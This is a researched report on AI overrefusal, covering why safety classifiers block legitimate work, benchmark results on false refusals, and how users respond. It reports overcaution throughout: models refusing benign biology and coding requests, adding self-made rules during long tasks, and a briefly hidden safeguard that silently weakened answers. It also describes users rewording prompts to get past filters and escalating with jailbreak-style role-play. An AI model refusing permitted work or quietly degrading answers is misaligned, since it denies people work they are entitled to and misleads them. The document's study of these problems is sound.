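# How users work around overcautious AI safeguards, and what it costs

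## How AI safeguards stop legitimate requests

An AI safeguard is any mechanism that stops or limits an AI system's answer to prevent misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself and add others as separate filters around it. The most elaborate ones are meant to stop people from using AI to build biological weapons or break into computer networks, but they also block requests from students and programmers who have no such aim. A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. If the request was legitimate, it is a false refusal, or overrefusal. Users who encounter one often look for a workaround, which is a change to the request, the tool or their routine that gets legitimate work past the block.

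Rob Patro's experience in June 2026 is fairly typical. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates from sequencing data how much of each RNA transcript a sample contains. He wanted to rewrite it from the programming language C++ into Rust without changing what it does, which required no new biology. He turned to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as its most capable public model. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), Patro recounts that he spent some time writing a detailed description of the port, with instructions for implementation and testing. When he submitted it, the system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds, rejected it, and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

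Accepting the offer would have got Patro an answer, and he had ported other programs with Opus models before. He could also have reworded the request, for instance by leaving out what the program is for, or explained that salmon already exists and that the port would change none of its science. He could have split the port into modules, many of which would contain little except C++. He could also have tried another company's model or given up on the plan. The rewrite did eventually happen, as salmon 2, but a count of refusals would include one refusal whether or not the block had ended the project.

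Anthropic itself recommends several of these workarounds. Its help page for an earlier model, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, tells users with a legitimate purpose to rephrase the question, add context about their use, or continue with the older Sonnet 4.

### Where a request can stop

One kind of safeguard is built into the model. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, which it does in a sentence or two of ordinary prose saying that it cannot help. The software around the model receives this refusal in the same form as any other answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these text refusals from blocks by filters, which carry a label that a program can detect.

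The filters are safety classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they rate as risky. An input classifier can block a request before the model writes anything. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (the API) then receive an empty answer, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless work can trigger blocks in both categories. The company still charges for biology requests that the input classifier blocks, to deter large-scale probing of the filter. It justifies the charge by the low number of false alarms it measures for these blocks.

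According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. It is hard to tell whether this explains the odder complaints. One bug report, quoted in the Register article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, describes a block in a session where the user had typed only "hello!" and the context contained no files or tool calls.

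DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Claude Opus 5. On every request, a probe first reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second model trained to judge the input and the output.

A classifier can also stop an answer after the user has begun to see it. Anthropic instructs developers to discard the fragment as incomplete. Other providers' filters may behave differently. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a single user reports that whole responses now vanish, whereas previously generation just stopped.

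What happens after a classifier flags a request depends on the product and its settings. By default, Anthropic's own apps pass the request to a less capable model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back, so any explanation of why the request is legitimate belongs in the edited message rather than in a follow-up.

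When a safeguard flags a request, app users get a weaker answer, but API users get none unless they have set up a fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this difference in its account of independent tests of Fable 5. Even when the fallback worked, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to another model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing.

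Users of the apps can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits and retries it or manually sends it to the weaker model. Someone at the keyboard may lose a minute, but a long unattended job could lose much more time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task but doesn't identify the mechanism. A few kinds of request, chiefly attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, get no fallback under any setting.

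For a short time in June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. When it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, the system weakened its answer. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a user could receive that answer without knowing anything was missing. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback within days. Its explanation for hiding the safeguard, which Willison (2026) reproduces, has some logic: people can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrow and produce very few false positives. But a hidden safeguard also removes the user's cue to rephrase or switch, so people build on the poor answer.

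Users remained suspicious after the safeguard ended. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that in November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models sabotage machine learning research, and built a tool that sends his Claude work to other models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers when it serves them, but said it had limited some AI research skills in training. He attributed some of the wider complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. This triggers no filter or notice, so the user may find out only by checking the work.

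### Why safeguards overshoot

Harmful and harmless requests share much of their vocabulary. In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complains that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and another user complains of being unable to get help with a security architect's résumé. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user recalls a game project that apparently ran into trouble over words like "explode" and "destroy". Sonnet 4.5's filters could even react to the long strings of characters that programmers' tools use to identify each change to a piece of code, because such strings look like messages hidden in cipher.

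Crude word matching may not explain every such case. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also switched to Opus 4.8 when a reporter asked it some simple questions about cancer, including how cancer misinformation spreads online. At launch, Anthropic routed most requests related to biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a classifier that correctly identified the topic as cancer might still have blocked the questions.

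A second difficulty is that much advanced work is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to grow a pathogen or purify a toxin presents a filter with the same step whoever sends it, and Anthropic adds that capable attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

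Expertise does not always settle whether a model's output is dangerous. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic reviewed the same evidence and concluded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, specialists spent two weeks on a handful of outputs that a classifier would have to sort in moments, with much less context.

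The remaining cause is that developers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with dual-use work towards the harmful end. A classifier in effect draws a boundary within this range and blocks everything on the harmful side. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. If the developer moves the boundary towards the harmless end, fewer harmful requests get through, but more harmless ones are blocked. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the developer chooses to block in this way.

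Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to "trigger on a set of requests that we know are likely benign", so a request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. For Fable 5, it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Many of the resulting false positives therefore come from the classifiers working as designed.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a system to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the boundary only a little, so with a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made a similar choice in response to the Amazon report. It trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine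 coding and debugging.

All this reflects a judgement that missing a harmful request does more damage than blocking a legitimate one. Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology queries at launch would frustrate legitimate users, but did it because misuse of the model in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Suppose, for example, that one missed harmful request does ten thousand times as much damage as one false alarm, and that a block prevents that damage. Blocking a whole class of requests then prevents more damage than it causes if more than about one in ten thousand of them is harmful. Anthropic also had a more commercial reason, which was that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

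That calculation needs an estimate of how much a false alarm harms the user, which a refusal count does not provide. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken triggers, and it doesn't measure what happened to users afterward. The reporter who asked about cancer misinformation probably lost very little by getting the answer from Opus 4.8. A programmer who rewords a prompt four times before it passes may leave four refusals in the record, while one who gives up on the task after the first attempt leaves only one and may have lost far more. Someone who has switched to another company's model leaves none, so the count can fall even when safeguards are doing more harm.

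Earlier refusals affect how a user sees the next one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, starts from the idea that people may take an occasional refusal for caution but repeated ones for incompetence. If so, the tenth refusal could do more harm than the first, even when the request is no more important. The harm a safeguard does to legitimate work therefore depends on what users do after a refusal and what they lose by doing it, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

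## Measuring how often legitimate requests are refused

Any estimate of the harm from false refusals has to start with how many there are. A provider's count of how often its safeguards trigger includes both mistaken and justified blocks, so researchers usually collect requests they have already judged harmless, send them to a model and count how many it refuses.

To measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests, test authors look for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A request for a birthday poem would be no use, because every model would write the poem. Test authors also add requests that the model should refuse, since otherwise a model with no safeguards would get a perfect score. The disallowed-content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are one-sided in the opposite direction.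 They check only that the model's output doesn't break policy, so a model that refused everything would pass. Ideally, the harmless and harmful requests match in topic, length and format, and differ only in how dangerous they are.

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Researchers therefore send each request several times. People or other AI models then label every response as an answer, a partial answer or a refusal. Researchers use these labels to calculate two error rates, the share of harmless requests that the model refused and the share of harmful ones that it answered.

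Researchers often combine the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts in a single number called Youden's J, which comes from diagnostic medicine. It is the share of prompts a model should refuse and does, minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. If one model refuses 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 40% of the benign ones, its J is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. A second model that refuses 90% and 5% has a J of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The second model scores higher because its refusal rate is only 8 points lower on the prompts it should refuse, but 35 points lower on the benign ones.

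The second model doesn't necessarily have the better safeguards. It misses five times as many harmful requests, and J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed harmful requests and a percentage point of refused legitimate ones. A developer who thinks a single miss could be catastrophic might reasonably choose the first model. J also doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the second model wrongly blocks about 5,000 of every 100,000 requests to stop 90 harmful ones. Both error rates are therefore worth reporting alongside J.

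### From fixed prompt lists to fresh ones

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) names XSTest as the first benchmark devoted to overrefusal. XSTest used 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

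Fixed lists of test prompts become less useful over time, because newer models may have trained on these public lists and scores bunch together near the top. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) instead generates new prompts for each run. To test overrefusal, it turns Wikipedia material into harmless questions with risky-sounding wording. Its ranking of 24 models on new safety prompts was almost unrelated to their ranking on older safety tests, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016 (identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0).

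Much of that mismatch came from averaging different kinds of tests. Two of the nine older tests looked for harmful language in the output, while the other seven checked whether models refused harmful prompts. With those seven alone, tau rose to 0.670, meaning that about five pairs of models in six came out in the same order. A buyer can therefore still learn something from an older refusal test, but it can easily rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order. These figures concern refusals of harmful prompts, and XSTest's ranking of overrefusal could hold up better or worse. Deniz and colleagues also report a "strong" link between safety and overrefusal, which agrees with the OR-Bench result.

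*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same tension in medicine. It tested 30 models on 31,920 benign health prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones, in seven categories such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Models tuned for safety refused up to 80% of the hardest benign prompts. Large models such as GPT-5 tended to refuse more than smaller ones. The 80% is a worst case on prompts chosen for their difficulty, so it shows where some models draw the line, but not how often hospital staff would be refused.

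### A matched test in protein design

If safety and overrefusal always rose together, every reliable safeguard would have to block a lot of legitimate work. Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, Inc., provide some of the most detailed evidence on this. (An unrelated benchmark from the EACL 2026 conference is also called RefusalBench.)

Their test has 47 matched triples, each setting the same protein-design task for three different targets. In one triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target and asks for a protocol. The target is EGFR, an ordinary human protein, in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents in the dual-use version. The researchers assigned targets to these tiers using fixed rules based on public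 databases, rather than judging each prompt by feel.

In May 2026 the researchers sent the resulting 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Every model had the same short system prompt (a developer's standing instruction, given before the user's request), which described it as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. A panel of three other AI models then sorted the responses into full answers, partial answers, indirect refusals (which deflect the request or address a different task), direct refusals and non-responsive output. The "strict" refusal rate, which combines direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Across all the models it was 20.0% for benign prompts and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

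The researchers also wrote 15 should-refuse prompts, which ask outright for something harmful and give no medical or defensive reason. The table shows seven of the 19 models, with J calculated from these prompts and the benign ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.92 |
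| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 have refusal rates at opposite ends of the range but almost the same J, because neither distinguishes much between harmful and harmless requests. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts and under 4% of the harmless ones. So a model can reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, at least when the harmful requests are this blatant.

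Weidener and colleagues calculate their main version of J by counting dual-use prompts as ones a model should refuse, which changes the ranking. Grok 4.20 drops to 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.13. But a protein that binds a toxin can help to detect or neutralize it, and the dual-use prompts state a legitimate research purpose, so Gemini's low score is a fault only if a model should refuse that work. The openly harmful prompts make a clearer comparison for measuring overrefusal, although there are only 15 of them and an attacker would rarely state a harmful purpose so openly.

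### The effect of the provider

Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian providers, though they had too few models to rule one out. Refusal rates did differ greatly by company. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of benign prompts and 93.1% of borderline ones, while the other providers' models averaged 12.9% and 16.5%. After adjusting for task type and risk tier, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic. If other models refused once for every ten answers they gave, Anthropic's would refuse about twice for every answer. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 78, because only four of the 18 models were Anthropic's.

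The judges labeled 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals with the same reason, a reference to safety policy. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates or filters rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. They therefore attribute the effect to everything between the user and the answer, including any filters. A biologist gets no answer either way, but the distinction matters to a provider that wants to fix the problem.

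Anthropic's refusal rate for benign prompts also depended on the task. It was lowest for predicting a protein's structure, at 10.1%, and reached 83.6% for designing an enzyme, even though the target was always a human protein with no biosecurity flag. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could act on the answer. They did not test reworded prompts, so there may be a simpler explanation, that the safeguards respond to keywords.

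A newer model can refuse more legitimate requests than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts in most of its trials, 21 of them benign, and accepted none that the earlier versions had refused. All three versions refused every prompt that should be refused, so the test showed no benefit from the change. The change may have made the model harder to jailbreak, which the test doesn't measure.

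On the online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the next version, Opus 4.8, has a benign refusal rate of 57%. The company had replaced two of its three judges by then, so the apparent improvement over Opus 4.7 is uncertain. The figure is still awkward for Anthropic because Opus 4.8 received Fable 5's flagged biology requests at launch, so a protein designer who accepted the fallback could well have been refused again.

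### Instructions and hedged answers

Refusal rates can also depend on the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of the test with five models, 36 of the prompts and four other system prompts. Under one that told the model to refuse when in doubt, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from almost zero to 86.7%, and Mistral Large 3's rose to 35.6%. The overall rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by less than seven percentage points across the four. A benchmark with one neutral instruction may therefore give a poor idea of how a product built on Nova Pro behaves, because the developer's system prompt can change the refusal rate so much.

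Another instruction described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Sonnet 4.6 refused benign prompts more often with this instruction (61.7% of the time) than with the original one (41.7%). The difference was 12 refusals in 60 attempts, on only 12 prompts. That is too little data to generalize from, but vouching for the user clearly doesn't always reduce refusals.

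A score that counts only full answers and refusals leaves out many partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts and partly answered another 64.3%, adding caveats and omitting substantive parts. Nine of the 18 leading models partly answered at least a tenth of the dual-use prompts and refused fewer than half. Some of these partial answers may contain a full protocol below a disclaimer and others almost nothing useful, but Weidener and colleagues have not yet graded their content.

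Hedging was at least as common on harmless work. Models refused 20.0% of benign prompts and gave incomplete or hedged answers to roughly another 18%. A biologist who receives a protocol without its key step may be no better off than one who receives a refusal. The share of benign requests that failed on this test could therefore be anywhere from 20% to about 38%, depending on how useful the hedged answers were.

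### Scoring errors

The labels can be wrong, sometimes by a wide margin. When Weidener and colleagues repeated the test with other system prompts, they had to assemble a new panel of judges because some of the original ones were unavailable. One new judge labeled 58.1% of the responses it judged "non-responsive", a label meant for empty, truncated or off-topic output. The other two used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. The researchers checked the affected responses and found long technical answers.

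When non-responsive output counted as refusal, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3% of requests with no system prompt. Without those labels, the figure was 15.0%. The mistake also made R1 seem to refuse less often when it was instructed to refuse in doubtful cases, whereas the corrected rate rose from 15.0% to 31.1%. R1 writes out long reasoning, which the faulty judge often failed to classify. The panel's rule for ties probably made the error worse, because it chose the most restrictive label and ranked "non-responsive" above an outright refusal.

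The main results look much sounder. On a sample of 150 prompts, a simple search for refusal phrases agreed with the original judges 97.3% of the time about whether the model had refused. However, the paper defines refusal inconsistently. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive output, while its results count direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini often deflects, so its refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second.

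The paper also describes DeepSeek R1 as refusing mainly scripting tasks, unlike other models. But by the strict count, R1 refused in only about one in 235 responses to benign prompts, which is too few to show a pattern. The scripting finding probably also comes from non-responsive output. Reading a sample of the supposed refusals would help anyone who uses a refusal benchmark, especially when a model writes at length or the test limits answer length.

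### Filters outside the model

A test can also miss refusals if it covers only part of the system. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the model without system-level safeguards, so that the model has to meet OpenAI's standard on its own. That is a sensible way to check the model, but a similar test of overrefusal would miss every request blocked by a filter outside the model.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark for AI agents, which use tools and files to carry out longer jobs. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 red-team tasks, which are fictional projects with a concealed biological hazard. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of the routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40% at the API. A test without the filter might have suggested that the system rarely blocks legitimate work.

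LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. Their refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which gives a J below zero. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91). LatchBio attributes these results to safeguards reacting to surface wording. The routine tasks often contained words like "pathogen", while the red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

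Harmful requests hidden in a data file are much harder to recognize than the 15 openly harmful prompts in protein design, so a system with a high J score there may still miss them.

LatchBio also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable before starting it, and suggests that this kind of reasoning may improve risk assessment. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks this way, up from 13%. But in one setup GPT-5.5 refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was only asked to do the work.

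A more recent result is better. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both. If it refused the 35.2% of routine tasks that it didn't complete, its J is about 0.24. xAI has an interest in this comparison, but LatchBio ran the tests. LatchBio also reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other systems relied mostly on outside moderation.

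Test results can be unrealistic even with the filters on. xAI ran HackerBench, its internal set of benign, harmful and dual-use cybersecurity tasks, on five models with each provider's standard safeguards in place. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 0.0% of the benign requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. The models differed much more on the harmful and dual-use requests, answering between 6.9% and 35.7% of them.

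Those zeros are hard to reconcile with live use. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones did, and acknowledges that they "can create friction for benign users". It also lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model, which would have little purpose if benign users were never blocked. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) studied real prompts from a student cyber-defence competition and found that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language.

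The most likely explanation is that HackerBench's benign tasks don't resemble harmful requests closely enough to trigger the filters. Chance may also contribute. If GPT-5.5's 1.1% is a single refusal, each model made about 90 benign attempts. A model with a true refusal rate of 3% would refuse none of 90 attempts about one time in 15. The comparison also omits Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic had made unusually broad. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune reported.

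### Rates in live use

Providers have traffic data that outside researchers lack, but they publish few figures from it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the launch estimate that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain dozens of requests, so the share of requests affected was probably lower.

The rate was much higher for some users. Most biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so a biologist could expect a fallback in most working sessions. If one session in 25 were about biology, and all of those sessions but no others triggered the safeguards, the average would be 4%, within Anthropic's figure, even though no biologist could use Fable 5 for biology.

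The same problem arises with the hidden safeguard on AI development work. WinBuzzer (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, but notes that the affected sessions were concentrated among people probing what frontier models can do. For someone who builds training systems all day, the safeguard could affect most of their requests.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten capability tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used the API could either retry a blocked task on Opus 4.8, which partly measures a different model, or score it as a failure, which makes a capable model look less able. For a study of overrefusal, it would be better to record fallbacks separately, because the user still gets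 an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

A model can therefore refuse often on a benchmark but rarely in live use. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign protein-design prompts, but if one request in a thousand were of that kind, those refusals would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate. To predict how often a group will be blocked, a provider needs the refusal rate for each kind of work and the group's mix of work. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, so it could presumably publish rates by request and by field.

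It would still have to find out which of the flagged requests were legitimate. A method OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol could help. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final response, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the output would break policy. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

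OpenAI's published forecasts cover unsafe model output, but a provider could also replay ordinary conversations with its filters on and ask specialists to judge the refused requests. The sample would be incomplete, since OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. It would also include users who have already adapted their prompts, so a microbiologist who has learned to leave out the word "pathogen" would appear to have no trouble.

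## What users do after a refusal

To find out what users do after a refusal, researchers have analyzed conversation logs, interviewed users and run experiments on the models.

Chat logs record what people type after a refusal, so they are the best source on rephrasing, at least within a single chat. They don't show what people do after leaving, because a log ends the same way whether someone gave up, went to a competitor or asked a colleague. Interviewers can ask about rephrasing, leaving and the motives for each, but they speak to few people and depend on what those people remember. In an experiment, researchers change one thing about a request, such as a sentence on who the user is, and compare how often a model refuses each version. The result shows whether a workaround would help, but not how many users try it.

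Research on workarounds is older than chatbots. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended largely on the personal burdens and benefits of complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, so an organization should save this limited willingness for the rules that matter most. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Workarounds occur in hospitals too, where nurses are supposed to scan barcodes on a medicine's package and the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* summarizes findings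 by Koppel and colleagues, who documented 15 types of workaround, such as sticking patients' barcodes onto a computer cart, and traced them to 31 causes. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which draws on observations in four Dutch hospitals, treats such practices as informal, temporary ways of handling exceptions to the normal procedure.

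People bypass a control when it takes more effort than they are willing to spend. This suggests that users who meet an AI refusal will try the easiest workarounds first, such as changing a few words, and leave once further attempts would take more effort than the answer is worth. The comparison is limited because a nurse who scans a barcode on a cart skips the check that protects the patient, while rewording a harmless question puts no one at risk.

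### Retrying or stopping

The most direct log evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who measured whether a refusal makes people stop talking to a chatbot. Refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave after one response anyway, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev instead used a large log to compare users who sent nearly identical prompts to the same model, which refused some and answered others because models' output is partly random. If chance decides which users get refused, any difference in what they do next is due to the refusal.

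Kireyev applied the method to two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, keeping only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. A statistical model adjusted for the remaining differences in content and risk. Thirteen samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. For the chatbot Koala-13b, the adjustment reduced the drop from 21 points to 3, which could be chance.

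These are only the extra departures that refusals caused, and many more users stopped replying after a refusal. Kireyev's counts imply that about 22,200 conversations in the 13 samples began with a refusal, and users sent a follow-up in 3,046 of them, or about 14%. Judging by the estimated effects, most of the rest would have ended there even if the model had answered. Some users may also have tried again in a new chat, which the analysis treats as a separate conversation. In six of the seven WildChat samples chosen for risky prompts, at least 76% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, so users had plenty of opportunity to do this.

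Kireyev also had a language model sort the follow-up messages. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request. Another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics such as role-play, manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% of follow-ups to ordinary answers. The remaining 22% included complaints and new topics. Most people who wrote back after a refusal therefore still wanted the same thing. But so few wrote back that users repeated or rephrased the request in their next message in the same chat after at most about 8% of refusals.

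Continued use is also a poor sign of satisfaction. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, users appeared 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. In 41% of their follow-ups, they sent a blank message, which made the model respond again. In a spot check of these conversations, the model often then produced what it had just refused. A company that looked only at activity could have mistaken these retries for engagement.

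These rates don't isolate the behavior of wrongly refused users. Kireyev selected for risky prompts, so many of the refusals were probably justified, and some of the people who escalated may have wanted something harmful. Both platforms attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. The effect can also vary with the audience, even for the same model. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic but 2.9 points in the sample chosen for risky prompts. A company would have to run the analysis on its own logs to learn how refusals affect its users.

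A single conversation also doesn't show whether the person ever came back. Kireyev cites Li and colleagues' (2020) study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. That fits the idea that users tolerate only a few failures, although these were ordinary errors and not safety refusals. The figures also cover only people who left, so the chance that someone will leave after one failure could still be low.

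### Recovery in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer and more typical set of conversations. Its sample is 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, drawn at random from Anthropic's free and paid consumer plans between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and groups similar ones, and gave the Stanford University researchers the totals, not the conversations themselves.

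Clio found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, but Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, and most of it had nothing to do with refusals. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, problems on both sides compounded each other, as when a vague request led the model to misunderstand what the user wanted. Limits on what the model could do accounted for 28.5%, vague requests alone for 18.8%, invented facts for 8.3%, and all other causes for only 2.4%. Some refusals could be counted in the larger categories, since a model that declines a request often says that it "can't" help, which a labeling model might mistake for a technical limit.

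Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In 49.7% they repaired the problem directly, for instance by correcting the model or pasting in a text it couldn't open. In another 22.3%, or about 11% of all the conversations in the study, they reformulated the request. They started over within the same chat in only 0.8%.

Reformulating worked less well than most other strategies. When users changed only the wording, 19.8% of conversations ended unproductively, meaning that the problem remained unsolved or the conversation stalled. The share was 40.4% when users reformulated after an image was removed, but it is unclear whether a safety filter removed those images, so this figure may have little to do with safeguards. When users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of conversations ended productively. The productive and unproductive shares for a strategy don't add up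 to 100%, because Clio labeled some outcomes as mixed.

They also don't show that users would do better to argue than to reword. People may argue when the model has made an obvious mistake it can easily fix, and reword when they have no idea what went wrong, as after a refusal with no explanation. If so, rewording would have a worse record even if it were the best option available.

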